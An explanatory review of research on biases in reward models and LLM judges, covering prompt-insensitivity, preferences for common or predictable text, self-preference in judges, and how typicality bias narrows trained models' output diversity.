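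The solution is fairly simple. For a pair of answers A and B, let Δ(x) be the model's score gap under prompt x. The prompt-free gap is the number d for which

average over x of σ(Δ(x) − d) = 1/2.

Once d is subtracted, the model favours neither answer on average over prompts, with more weight given to prompts that were likelier to produce those two answers. The left side falls steadily as d rises, so binary search can find d without a second reward model. d resembles an ordinary average of the gaps but is less affected by extreme values. If the gaps under three equally likely prompts are 0, 0 and 9, their mean is 3, while d is about 1.1.

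The prompt-free gap d includes both the surface prior and whatever makes one answer more useful across the prompts considered, such as being accurate or covering more cases. In the egg example, the plain answer with the altitude advice led by 1.5 when the user had mentioned the altitude and trailed by 0.5 when the user hadn't. If those two prompts are equally likely, d is 0.5 in favour of the plain answer, because σ(1) and σ(−1) average to 1/2, even though the model's surface preference was 0.5 in favour of the list. A large d shows only that the model could have chosen between the answers without the question, which may be for good reasons.

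This matters for the training method that Mao and colleagues build on the split. At each step they compute the prompt-free gap for a batch of preference pairs, update the reward model on the pairs where the gap is small, and return the rest to the pool for later, so that the model learns from pairs in which the better answer depends on the question. In toy examples, the extracted prompt-free gaps reflected the model's bias toward features of the answer alone. On standard datasets, reward models trained this way outperformed strong baselines. But the method also postpones pairs in which one answer would be worse under any question, and those are good training examples.

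A controlled comparison in *Poolwise* supports the idea that the training objective affects how much a model uses the question. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small Qwen3 models on the same HelpSteer2 pairs, some to learn only which answer was preferred, through the Bradley–Terry loss, and others to predict each answer's rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, an unrelated prompt lowered the Bradley–Terry models' scores by 2.00 standard deviations and the rating models' scores by 2.75. At 0.6 billion, the figures were 1.88 and 2.51. The difference shrank but remained when the two groups swapped training settings such as the learning rate. Most of the benefit seems to come from the detail in the ratings, because models trained to predict only 1 for the chosen answer and 0 for the rejected one were no more sensitive to the prompt than the Bradley–Terry models.

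The Bradley–Terry models still picked the preferred answer in unseen pairs slightly more often, at 75% against 74% for the larger size and 73% against 69% for the smaller. So a benchmark that counts correct picks among answers to the same question can fail to show that a model uses the question weakly.

### When the question asks for another style

A benchmark can catch this only if the answer a model should prefer changes with the question. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, built such a benchmark around style. They started from 1,097 tasks in chat, writing, reasoning and safety, and had language models write four answers to each that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then compared the four answers and wrote a new prompt for each, designed to make that answer the right choice. For a task about defining armed robbery, one prompt asks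 for a precise legal definition, which suits a terse and formal answer. Another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop, which suits a chatty one.

In this design, each of the four answers is the right choice under its own prompt. A model that prefers the same answer in a pair under both prompts is therefore right once and wrong once. However strong its bias toward lists or long answers, it scores exactly 50% on pairs, leaving aside ties, which count as errors, and exactly 25% when picking the best of four.

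Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the best of 24 evaluators on pairs, scored 70% on them and found the right answer among four 49% of the time. Reward models therefore change their ranking when the question asks for a different style, but far from reliably. If this model never switched in the wrong direction, its 70% on pairs means it switched correctly on 40% of them and kept the same favourite on the other 60%. Any wrong switches would require as many extra correct ones. Tulu 3, the model that reacted least to unrelated prompts in *Poolwise*, scored 63% on pairs.

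Two policies trained with the method of Rafailov and colleagues, which can also serve as evaluators, scored only 54% and 55%. They ranked the four answers identically under three wordings of the same request 56% and 59% of the time, about as often as the best reward model, at 58%. But a model that ignores the prompt will also be very consistent, so consistency means little without accuracy. Qwen3-235B, a much larger LLM judge that ranked all four answers at once, matched the best reward model's accuracy, at 70% on pairs and 49% among four. But it gave the same ranking under all three wordings only 16% of the time.

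Some errors in RMGAP have causes other than a reward model's fixed preferences. Language models wrote the answers and the prompts, and some prompts may suit more than one answer. Two other models screened them, and people checked a random fifth of the tasks. Differences in style can also be too slight to detect. Zhou and Li suggest that this happens in the reasoning tasks, where the best reward model scored only 66%, because a derivation or code leaves less room for style.

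The benchmark is also easier for evaluators than ordinary use, because each prompt was written to signal the style it calls for. Most users don't do that, and a model that often picks the same answer even when the prompt points to another will probably change its choice even less often when the prompt doesn't mention style.

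## Common words and predictable text

Users sometimes ask for a formal or short answer but rarely for common words, so an evaluator that scores familiar wording higher usually has no basis for this in the prompt. Familiarity can mean either frequency or predictability. A word's frequency is how often it occurs in the language as a whole. A text's predictability, measured by perplexity, is how probable its tokens are under a particular model, given the tokens before them. "Aorta" is an infrequent word, but it is easy to predict after "the largest artery in the body is the". The evidence below on reward models concerns frequency, and the evidence on LLM judges concerns predictability.

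### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer, about 128,000 tokens for the models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2. Nine of the ten models ranked in the top twenty on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models.

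Chatbots seldom give one-token answers, but they are useful here because they all have the same length in tokens and contain no lists or paragraphs, so those features can't explain why one answer outscores another. The question is also badly underspecified because it gives no criteria for greatness.

The researchers repeated the exercise with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest". For each version, they fitted a regression that predicts a word's score from the logarithm of its frequency in English. The table shows how many of the ten models had a positive and statistically significant slope, meaning that more common words tended to score higher.

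| Question asks for | Frequency alone | Controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| the best thing | 10 | 2 |
| the greatest thing | 8 | 5 |
| the worst thing | 7 | 8 |

The second column of results controls for sentiment, because positive words may be more common in English than negative ones. Positive words are also better answers to "best", so a model could score common words higher there without responding to frequency. They are poor answers to "worst", so the same correlation would lower the scores of common words. As expected, controlling for sentiment weakened the frequency effect for "best" and "greatest" and strengthened it for "worst". Much of the raw result for "best" therefore seems to come from the words' meaning. "Worst" gives the clearest sign of a frequency preference, since eight models still scored common words higher after the adjustment.

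These counts are fragile. The adjusted count is 2 for "best" and 5 for "greatest", even though the words mean nearly the same thing and the models' scores for the two questions were highly consistent. Some slopes are probably close to the significance threshold. The sentiment list may also cover only some of the words, which would leave the adjusted regression with less data and make a real effect harder to detect.

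Rare words can still score very well. In a small Gemma-based model, "felicity" outscored the lower-case "love", and "sonder", a recently coined word for the realization that strangers have lives as full as one's own, was also near the top. A more serious problem is that the regression has no human comparison, so it can't show how much of the preference for common words is excessive. Some of it may be correct, since most people would probably call "happiness" a better answer than "felicity".

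Christian and colleagues also searched for longer high-scoring answers, using an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. One of the highest-scoring answers it found to "What is the best thing ever?" ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" Many of the others were also ungrammatical, and emoji were common. A language model would assign such text a low probability, so this reward model evidently doesn't give its highest scores to the most predictable answers. But an algorithm that maximizes a score tends to find a model's strangest errors, which are weak evidence of how it ranks two ordinary answers.

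### A possible leak from the base model

Christian and colleagues found the frequency effect surprising, because a reward model is supposed to add information about helpfulness and harmlessness, and a language model already encodes which words are common. They suggest that something carries over from the base model into the scores. This is plausible because the scoring layer uses an internal state that earlier training shaped for predicting the next token, and word frequency helps with that task. Preference training then corrects the scores only where they put the training pairs in the wrong order, so a bonus for common words can remain if it never causes such an error.

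A leak of this kind would matter in KL-regularized training because the reference model already gives common words a high probability, and the reward would raise it further.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether reward models inherit value biases from their base models. They used the same ten reward models, 54 versions of the question and a list of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success", or communion, such as "love". When the question asked for something good, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The original language models' next-word probabilities differed in the same direction, even before instruction tuning.

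The researchers then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same preference data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed early and stabilized about a third of the way through training. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more. When the researchers added Qwen as a third base model, its gap from the other two remained even after 100,000 pairs. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, though they were trained with a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its biases.

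Base-model probabilities can therefore influence reward scores, and that influence can persist through a good deal of preference training. This makes the leakage explanation more credible but doesn't confirm it for word frequency. The experiment compares Llama with Gemma, so any preference the two share cancels out, and they would probably share a general preference for common words.

### Why self-preference might be a taste for predictable text

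Research on predictability in LLM judges grew partly out of attempts to explain self-preference, a judge's tendency to overrate its own outputs, which occurs even when the judge isn't told which answer is its own. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) proposed in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that judges favour text they find predictable, and that their own text is predictable to them.

Researchers used 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations with human votes, and eight of the models that had written answers also served as judges. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with people 94% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42% of the time when they preferred the other answer. This 52-point difference was the largest among the eight judges.

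To test their explanation, Wataoka and colleagues used the judge to compute the perplexity of both answers to each question, then sorted the pairs into bins by the difference. Within each bin, they compared how often the judge chose the first answer with how often people did. The human votes account for quality, because people should also prefer predictable answers if those answers are better.

Four of the six judges in this test favoured low-perplexity answers clearly more than people did. The other two, Dolly and StableLM, were weak models and did not show this pattern. Several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models added later also responded to perplexity more strongly than people. Wataoka and colleagues then split the pairs by whether the judge had written one of the answers. At similar perplexity differences, the four judges chose their own answers about as often as they chose other models' answers.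 Each judge's own answers were also more predictable to it on average. A preference for predictable text could therefore be enough to explain self-preference.

GPT-4, the judge with the largest self-preference, is missing from this test because the researchers couldn't obtain its perplexities. Noise in the human votes could also make a fair judge look biased. If the more predictable answer in a bin deserves to win 80% of the time, but 30% of the votes are coin flips, people would choose it only 71% of the time, and a perfectly fair judge would seem to overvalue predictability by nine percentage points. A preference for long answers could also produce part of the pattern, because the bins don't hold length constant. Later tokens in a text are usually easier to predict than the first few, so longer answers tend to have lower perplexity.

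### Separating self-preference from quality

GPT-4's 52 points may overstate its bias. People preferred its answer in 88% of the decided pairs, so its answer was usually the better one. The few pairs it lost would then include a larger share of careless or unusual votes, which even a fair judge would agree with less often.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *Beyond the Surface* by subtracting an estimate of quality. They modelled the probability that a judge picks its own answer as σ(δ + b), where δ is the true quality gap and b is the judge's bias towards itself. This has the same form as the egg example, with b in place of the preference for lists. A panel of three other models estimates σ(δ), and the judge's self-preference is the average difference between σ(δ + b) and that estimate. On 100 pairs, the panel's choice matched human annotators' 74% of the time.

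The subtraction can reverse a conclusion. Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B, giving them a win rate of 52.3% when the panel gave them 54.5%. Llama gave them 50.0%, so comparing only the two models' judgments would suggest that Qwen favoured itself.

The score can overstate self-preference in poor judges. Chen and colleagues report self-preference of 41.7 percentage points for the smallest Qwen model, with 0.5 billion parameters, and 2.1 points for the version with 14 billion. They conclude that larger models favour themselves less. But each Qwen model competed against the same 70-billion-parameter Llama, and the panel presumably judged the smallest one the loser in nearly every comparison. A judge that chose at random would still pick its own answer half the time, so its score would be close to 50 points even if it had no self-preference.

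Chen and colleagues also had another model rewrite both answers in the same style. Self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for the Llama-3.1-8B base model and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B version. The rewriting changed the content very little, so some of the self-preference probably depends on wording. This could be because judges prefer predictable text, or because they recognize their own writing and the rewriting disguises it.

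Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, separate preference from quality without a panel of reference judges. They studied a related bias, in which a judge favours answers from its own model family. Judges from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared answers from all four, and no judge saw its own output. Let P(j, c) be the average support that judge family j gives to answers from family c, and write

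P(j, c) = 0.5 + b(c) + g(j, c).

Here b(c) is the general strength of family c's answers, and g(j, c) is any extra support from judge j. The g values sum to zero across judges and across answer families, and the b values sum to zero across families. The better measure of bias keeps the answers fixed and compares a family's support from its own judge with its average support from the other three. The b terms cancel, leaving 4/3 · g. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its average support for the other three families gives 4/3 · (b + g), so a family that writes good answers will look biased.

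On the first measure, Qwen's bias is 16.0 percentage points and Yi's is −0.4. On the second, both are 7.6 points. The first measure overstated Qwen's bias because Qwen's answers were the strongest, and understated Yi's because Yi's were the weakest. All four families showed a positive bias on the second measure, averaging 6.7 points.

### How much predictability explains

Awuni and colleagues also measured how predictable each answer was to each judge. Answers from the judge's own family were more predictable, with an average perplexity of about 2, against about 4 for other families' answers. The researchers then predicted the judges' choices from shared family, quality, length and other features, with and without this measure of predictability. Sharing a family with the judge multiplied an answer's odds of winning by about 1.35 when the measure was left out and about 1.12 when it was included.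 Including it reduced the underlying coefficient for shared family by 61%, but the remaining effect was still statistically significant.

Awuni and colleagues stress that the 61% does not show how much of the bias predictability causes. Something else, such as a shared standard for what a good answer contains, could make same-family text both more predictable to the judge and more likely to be preferred. The figure could also be too low, because they measured predictability only on the first 400 characters of each answer. When a variable is measured imperfectly, a regression attributes part of its effect to correlated variables, in this case family membership.

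Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied self-preference on tasks with checkable answers. They had twelve models grade each other's outputs one criterion at a time. Two of their benchmarks, IFEval (which tests instructions such as avoiding commas) and LiveCodeBench (which runs code against tests), have criteria that a program can verify. Among the criteria that an output had failed, they counted how often a judge wrongly passed it. They measured self-preference as the rate of wrong passes for the judge's own outputs divided by the average rate for unrelated models' outputs, so 1 means no self-preference.

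On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own code had failed, but only 1.9% of the tests that unrelated models' code had failed, a ratio of about 20. Most other judges had much smaller ratios, and on IFEval only two were clearly above 1. To check whether GPT-5's mistakes were just harder to spot, Pombal and colleagues grouped the outputs by how accurately all twelve judges graded them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and fell to zero in the easiest. Favouritism towards familiar text could explain this, but a model that misunderstands a problem while writing the code may also misunderstand it again while grading.

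For nine open-weight judges, the researchers could also sort outputs by perplexity. If predictability fully explained self-preference, a judge would treat its own outputs like any others of similar perplexity. Among the most predictable quarter of outputs, the self-preference ratio was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench and 1.03 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria. Both ratios were statistically distinguishable from 1. On IFEval the ratio was 0.94, so no self-preference remained. The other three quarters contained too few of the judges' own outputs to be informative.

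Matching by quarter is coarse, because a judge's own outputs may still be the most predictable ones within the quarter. Pombal and colleagues asked each judge whether it had written each output, and the answer separated the cases better than predictability did. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for a judge's own outputs that it recognized and 0.72 for those it didn't. The difference was smaller on HealthBench (1.01 against 0.78) and IFEval (1.16 against 1.09). Across all twelve judges, the LiveCodeBench ratio also rose with output length, from 0.90 for a judge's shortest outputs to 5.32 for its longest.

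Translations offer another test, because judges usually predict text less well in languages they have seen less of. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave judges a right and a wrong answer to each multiple-choice question, with one answer in English and the other in another language. They told the judges to ignore language, but most still favoured English answers when the question was in English.

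A preference for predictable text seems to explain only part of this. The correlation between perplexity and preference was −0.3 to −0.4, so a straight line would explain roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. Adding the answer's language to the regression explained more, especially for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese. The researchers had to estimate the perplexity of short answers after another model had rewritten them to match the judge's usual phrasing, and they acknowledge that noise in this procedure could make language seem more important than it is. The 400-character measure has the same problem. Still, a judge may process Yoruba poorly, which could affect its verdict in ways that perplexity doesn't capture.

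### Following judges through training

The studies of LLM judges described so far mostly tested finished models. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) asked how a preference for predictable text might arise. Training a raw language model into an assistant makes its writing more predictable. If the same training also made the model prefer predictable writing when judging, it would reward other models for becoming more predictable too.

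They followed two open families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through fine-tuning on example answers and then preference training with the method of Rafailov and colleagues. OLMo-2 also has a final stage of reinforcement learning. At each stage, the model wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, such as one about the last phone call ever made. After dropping a few empty outputs, the researchers had 1,389 stories.

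The researchers measured predictability by the average surprise per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity. In an early version, short stories looked unpredictable only because a reader model had no context for predicting the first few tokens. The one-word story "Silence", for example, got a very high score. They fixed this by placing the writing prompt before each story.

Each judge then compared 200 pairs of stories from the other family, in both orders. Base models can't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers used the probability that the next token would be A or B after a question about which response was better. They first checked that each judge preferred intact stories to the same words in random order, then regressed the probability on the difference in surprise, with length held constant.

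The second column of the table gives the change in surprise from the base stage, measured by the other family's base model. A negative slope in the third column means the judge favours predictable stories. The last two columns give the percentage of tests in which the judge chose the intact story, first when asked for the "better" one and then when asked for the "more creative" one.

| Model | Surprise of its stories | Slope as judge, "better" | Intact chosen, "better" | Intact chosen, "more creative" |
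|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | baseline | −0.057 | 100 | 95 |
| OLMo-2 fine-tuned | −9.2% | −0.048 | 97 | 47 |
| OLMo-2 preference-trained | −7.0% | −0.064 | 98 | 47 |
| OLMo-2 final | −7.7% | −0.069 | 98 | 48 |
| Zephyr base | baseline | +0.024 | 97 | 88 |
| Zephyr fine-tuned | −24.9% | +0.023 | 88 | 13 |
| Zephyr preference-trained | −24.0% | +0.076 | 98 | 40 |

Fine-tuning clearly changed the writing but hardly changed the judges' preferences. For Zephyr, the drop of about a quarter corresponds to a fall in perplexity from 8.2 to 4.9. The two stories in a typical pair for the OLMo-2 judges differed by 0.40 on the surprise scale, so the base judge's slope of −0.057 gives the more predictable story an advantage of 2.3 percentage points. By the best estimates, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable story was as much as one percentage point stronger than its base model's.

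The test used only ten prompts, so the true growth could be larger than measured. Nik Khah and Bahreini calculated a one-sided 95% upper bound of 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differed most in predictability. The bound is small in absolute terms, but it would allow OLMo-2's original preference to double. They calculated it after seeing the main results, and they warn that resampling only ten prompts may make it too low.

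Chen and colleagues also found that training a base model into an assistant does not necessarily make it a more biased judge. In one set of comparisons, the Llama-3.1-8B base model had a self-preference of 25.6 points, while its trained version had 0.2, though the base model may simply have been a poor judge.

Training had larger effects on other habits. Zephyr's preference for longer stories more than doubled when the question asked which was better, while OLMo-2's judges leaned increasingly towards shorter ones. The researchers had cut stories off at 220 tokens, so some of the longest ended mid-sentence, which may have affected both results. Asking which story was more creative also stopped working after training. Zephyr's fine-tuned model chose the scrambled text 87% of the time, perhaps because it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual". Most of the other trained judges largely chose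 whichever story came first, so they fell back on position rather than familiarity when the criterion was unclear.

The study can't show whether any of these judges prefers predictable text for its own sake, because every pair compared stories from two different training stages, and later stages write more predictably. When the researchers controlled for training stage on longer stories, the small slopes of two of the three trained OLMo-2 judges changed sign under "better". A cleaner comparison would need stories from one model that are equally good but differ in predictability.

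Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce such pairs with Zephyr in three ways. Asking for an improbable story made no measurable difference. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, made stories less predictable but left some incoherent. In one, a character's map shows a river that hasn't existed for centuries. Choosing the least predictable of several ordinary stories also produced broken plots. They read eight pairs without knowing which story was which and preferred the more predictable one in six. They didn't give these pairs to a judge, because a judge that chose the predictable story might have been choosing the better one.

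### How far the evidence goes

A link between word frequency and reward model scores is reasonably well established for one-word answers, and for "worst" it remains in most models after adjusting for sentiment. It is not yet known whether the link affects the choice between two ordinary paragraphs, or whether reward models rate common words more highly than people do.

For LLM judges, the link with predictability is stronger and holds for full-length answers, at least in open-weight models. It probably explains part of self-preference and family preference, but probably not all of either, given the results on code and translated answers. It is harder to say how much of the link is bias, because predictable text is often better. These studies include no perplexity measurements for proprietary judges such as GPT-4 and GPT-5.

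None of this evidence shows that familiarity matters more when context is missing. The one-word questions and the story prompts are both very open-ended, but neither study compares them with a well-specified version of the same task. The story results are evidence against a large effect in small judges. Those prompts left almost everything about a good story open, yet with length held constant, predictability made a difference of only a few percentage points on a typical pair. The test from the egg example could settle this if it used two equally good answers that differ only in predictability.

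Human votes may not be a neutral standard for such a test, because human raters also seem to prefer typical text. A reward model can learn this bias from their labels.

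## How a preference for typical answers narrows a trained model

A chatbot asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same joke every time, while the base language model behind it would have given more varied answers. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trace part of it to typicality bias, a preference, among equally good answers, for those to which a base model assigns higher probability. They cite psychological research showing that people tend to like what is familiar and to trust text that is easy to read.

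### Testing human ratings for the bias

HelpSteer, one of the collections used in the swapped-prompt tests, has separate human ratings for an answer's correctness and its overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues formed 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. They computed each answer's average log-probability per token under two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. Then they fitted a Bradley–Terry model that used the difference between the two answers' averages to predict which one people had rated more helpful.

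The coefficient on that difference, α, was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07. At these values, an answer that leads by one standard deviation in log-probability wins about 59% of the time.

Two answers with the same correctness rating can still differ in clarity or completeness, however, and a base model may well assign the clearer one a higher probability. The regression also doesn't control for length, which is linked to predictability. Some of α may therefore reflect real quality or a preference for length.

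When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and added correctness as a second predictor, α fell to 0.46 and 0.49. Typicality might matter more when two answers are equally correct. But the reported odds ratios imply that answers in the matched pairs also differed in log-probability only about half as much as those in the full set. If the effect levels off at large differences, the full set would give a smaller coefficient anyway.

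A second test used five smaller base models and 2,500 pairs from each of four more datasets. The preferred answer was the more likely one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, with the lowest rates on a set of human-rated summaries. This is weaker evidence about human taste, because the test didn't match answers on correctness and GPT-4 had labelled one of the datasets.

### How a small bias sharpens a policy

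Suppose a reward model has learned the bias, so that its score is

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + α · log reference(y | x),

where q is the answer's true quality. Putting this into the exact solution for KL-regularized training gives

policy(y | x) ∝ reference(y | x) · exp(q(x, y) / β) · exp(α · log reference(y | x) / β).

The last factor is just reference(y | x) raised to the power α/β, so

policy(y | x) ∝ reference(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(q(x, y) / β).

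Among equally good answers, the quality factor is the same and cancels, leaving only the reference model's probability raised to a power. Any positive α makes that exponent larger than 1, so the policy gives the likeliest of these answers a larger share of the probability than the reference model did. Lowering the sampling temperature has the same effect.

Take two equally good answers with reference probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and let α be 0.5 and β be 0.1. The exponent is 6. Since 0.6⁶ is about 0.047 and 0.4⁶ is about 0.004, the policy gives the answers probabilities of about 0.92 and 0.08. Without the bias, the probabilities would have stayed at 0.6 and 0.4.

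If the less typical answer is instead better by 0.5, it wins 93% of the time, even though α hasn't changed. The fixed preference determined the outcome only when the answers were tied, which is consistent with the constant-weight claim.

A bonus for lists could also change the outcome in a single case like this one. But typicality bias always favors the answers the reference model is already most likely to give, so it narrows the output on any prompt with many good answers.

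However, Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is a sum over tokens. If all the answers are T tokens long, a bias towards a high average gives an exponent of 1 + α/(βT). With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the exponent is 6.7 for a one-token answer but only about 1.06 for a 100-token answer, which is like lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.95. The measured bias would still narrow the model's output, but for long answers it looks too weak to cause a severe collapse by itself.

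### Variety lost before preference training

The derivation covers only preference training, but much of the variety disappears earlier. Zhang and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 write poems at successive stages of training, and scored diversity by how much the poems differed in meaning. The base model scored 45.4%. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers, which uses no preference labels, reduced this to 20.8% and accounted for about 70% of the total loss. Preference training then roughly halved the score to 10.8%.

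In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 across 15 tasks, with 16 answers to each prompt. The table shows how each post-training stage changed the diversity of the answers' meanings, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
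|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Think was trained on reasoning traces from only two teacher models. Instruct started from Think's fine-tuned version, then trained on examples from more varied sources and regained some variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the choice of data largely determines where the collapse happens.

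Typicality bias could still be involved. The teachers were trained assistants, and may have passed on a narrowness from their own preference training. Instruct did lose 23 points from preference training, but the data included pairs judged by a GPT model, so any bias in those labels did not necessarily come from humans.

Losing some of this variety was an improvement, because a model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer different answers. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for only 38% of the loss on one set of programming problems, but 83% on a test of following instructions. Stories have no wrong answers to remove. For each prompt, the base model's 16 stories amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones, compared with 2.6 for the trained models, Think and Instruct, yet an LLM judge preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time.

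Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to narrow a model, either. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured how often two independent answers from a model match, and divided this by how often two people's answers match. A ratio above 1 means the model is too narrow, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied. On three opinion surveys, three of four small instruction-tuned models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 human answers, all four models had ratios within 10% of 1.

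For computer programs, the researchers compared structure instead of exact matches. The two Qwen models started out more varied than human programmers and the two Gemma models less varied, and fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four towards the human level. Too little training data could move a model further from the human level in either direction. Qwen3.5-2B started close to 1 on the surveys, but a small amount of fine-tuning raised it to 2.22 on one of them. In a simulation, tiny models trained from scratch on the smallest datasets ended up too varied.

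Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the difference between the two matching probabilities can't exceed the square root of KL(target ‖ model). A model that imitates its examples closely must therefore reproduce their variety, whether they come from thousands of people or from two teachers. In preference training, however, more data doesn't preserve variety if the labels favour typical text, because the policy that best meets the training objective is narrower than the reference model. More labels with the same bias would only bring the model closer to that policy.

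### Elias in the lighthouse

Fiction provides an easily measured example of lost variety. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four models from different developers for 20,000 stories, using prompts no more specific than "Write a story". At least one of just eleven words, including "Elias", "Elara" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88.3% of the stories. About half had a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character called Elias.

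These words are uncommon. "Elias" appeared 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories, but only 52.7 times per million in the stories used to train Olmo 3 after pretraining and 2.7 times per million in contemporary novels. If typicality bias were a preference for frequent words, it would predict a more common name, such as John.

The formula, however, uses the probability of an answer given the prompt, and a name that is rare overall can still be likely after "Write a story", just as "aorta" is likely after the right sentence. The reference model in preference training has also usually been fine-tuned already, and may have learned the name from a few examples. Suppose it gives Elias a probability of 4% and each of 32 other names 3%. An exponent of 6 raises Elias to about 15%. The formula can widen a slight lead, but it doesn't explain where the lead came from.

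Hamilton and Mimno looked for the source of this pattern in Olmo 3's training data. At least one of the eleven words appeared in 3.0% of the stories used for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% of those used for preference training and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. The increase is consistent with a preference for such stories, but the count for preference training includes only the accepted answer in each pair. Comparing it with the rejected answers would show whether the labels favoured Elias or whether he was already equally common in both. Hamilton and Mimno suggest another possible cause, that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content and towards the safest stories they have seen.

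*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) studied names in 44,782 stories by 20 models in four languages. With ordinary prompting, two characters picked at random from one model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time. Except for Leo in French, none of the five most frequent names was among the five most popular names in the civil registry.

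Forbidding each model's 20 most frequent names reduced the repetition, but new names began to recur, such as "Hemlock" in Gemma's stories and "Fitzwilliam" in another model's. The share of characters in English stories whose names appear in the registry fell from 52% to 20%. A sharpened distribution would produce this pattern, since removing its most likely answers leaves the next ones sharpened too. However, any distribution that strongly favours a few names would also produce it.

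### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, a remedy that needs no retraining. The user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. A collapsed model asked for one joke returns its most likely joke, but its most likely reply to a request for five with probabilities is a set, which can contain varied jokes. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a reply could reproduce the base model's distribution if the stated probabilities were accurate, but the proof doesn't guarantee that a real model's will be.

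In one test, a direct request to name a US state produced California 95% of the time. But the probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet stated for the states, averaged over ten trials, were close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of web text.

The next table gives diversity scores for creative writing, averaged over models, where 100 is the maximum.

| Task | One answer per request | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
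|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

By this measure, most of the gain comes from asking for a list. Human ratings of jokes followed the same pattern, with direct requests scoring 1.83 on a four-point scale of dissimilarity, lists 2.93 and verbalized sampling 3.01. For stories, asking for a list barely changed the rating (2.76, against 2.74 for direct requests), but adding probabilities raised it to 3.06.

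*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found little benefit from asking for probabilities on simple questions with many possible answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, a plain request for all of them covered 93% of the possibilities, while the original verbalized-sampling prompt covered 78%. The plain request covered only 76% when it was placed in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's message, so most of the gap came from that placement.

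The trained model can still produce varied answers, whichever part of the prompt brings them out. With verbalized sampling, Tulu 3's diversity on poems stayed near 30% at every stage of training, while with direct requests it fell to 10.8%. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at generation time can't fix the collapse alone, but the change they tested was switching off a model's reasoning, which didn't increase variety.

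Verbalized sampling can slightly lower quality. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, its standard form lowered quality scores by 4.3 points for two smaller models and 2.7 for two larger ones. Having the model reason first, or spreading the request over several turns, avoided nearly all of this loss and raised the larger models' scores. A judge that prefers predictable writing would exaggerate this loss, although Nik Khah and Bahreini found little such preference in the small judges they tested. On questions with many correct answers, verbalized sampling lowered precision from 100% to 96% but raised the share of correct answers that the models produced from 10% to 67%, compared with 64% for a plain list.

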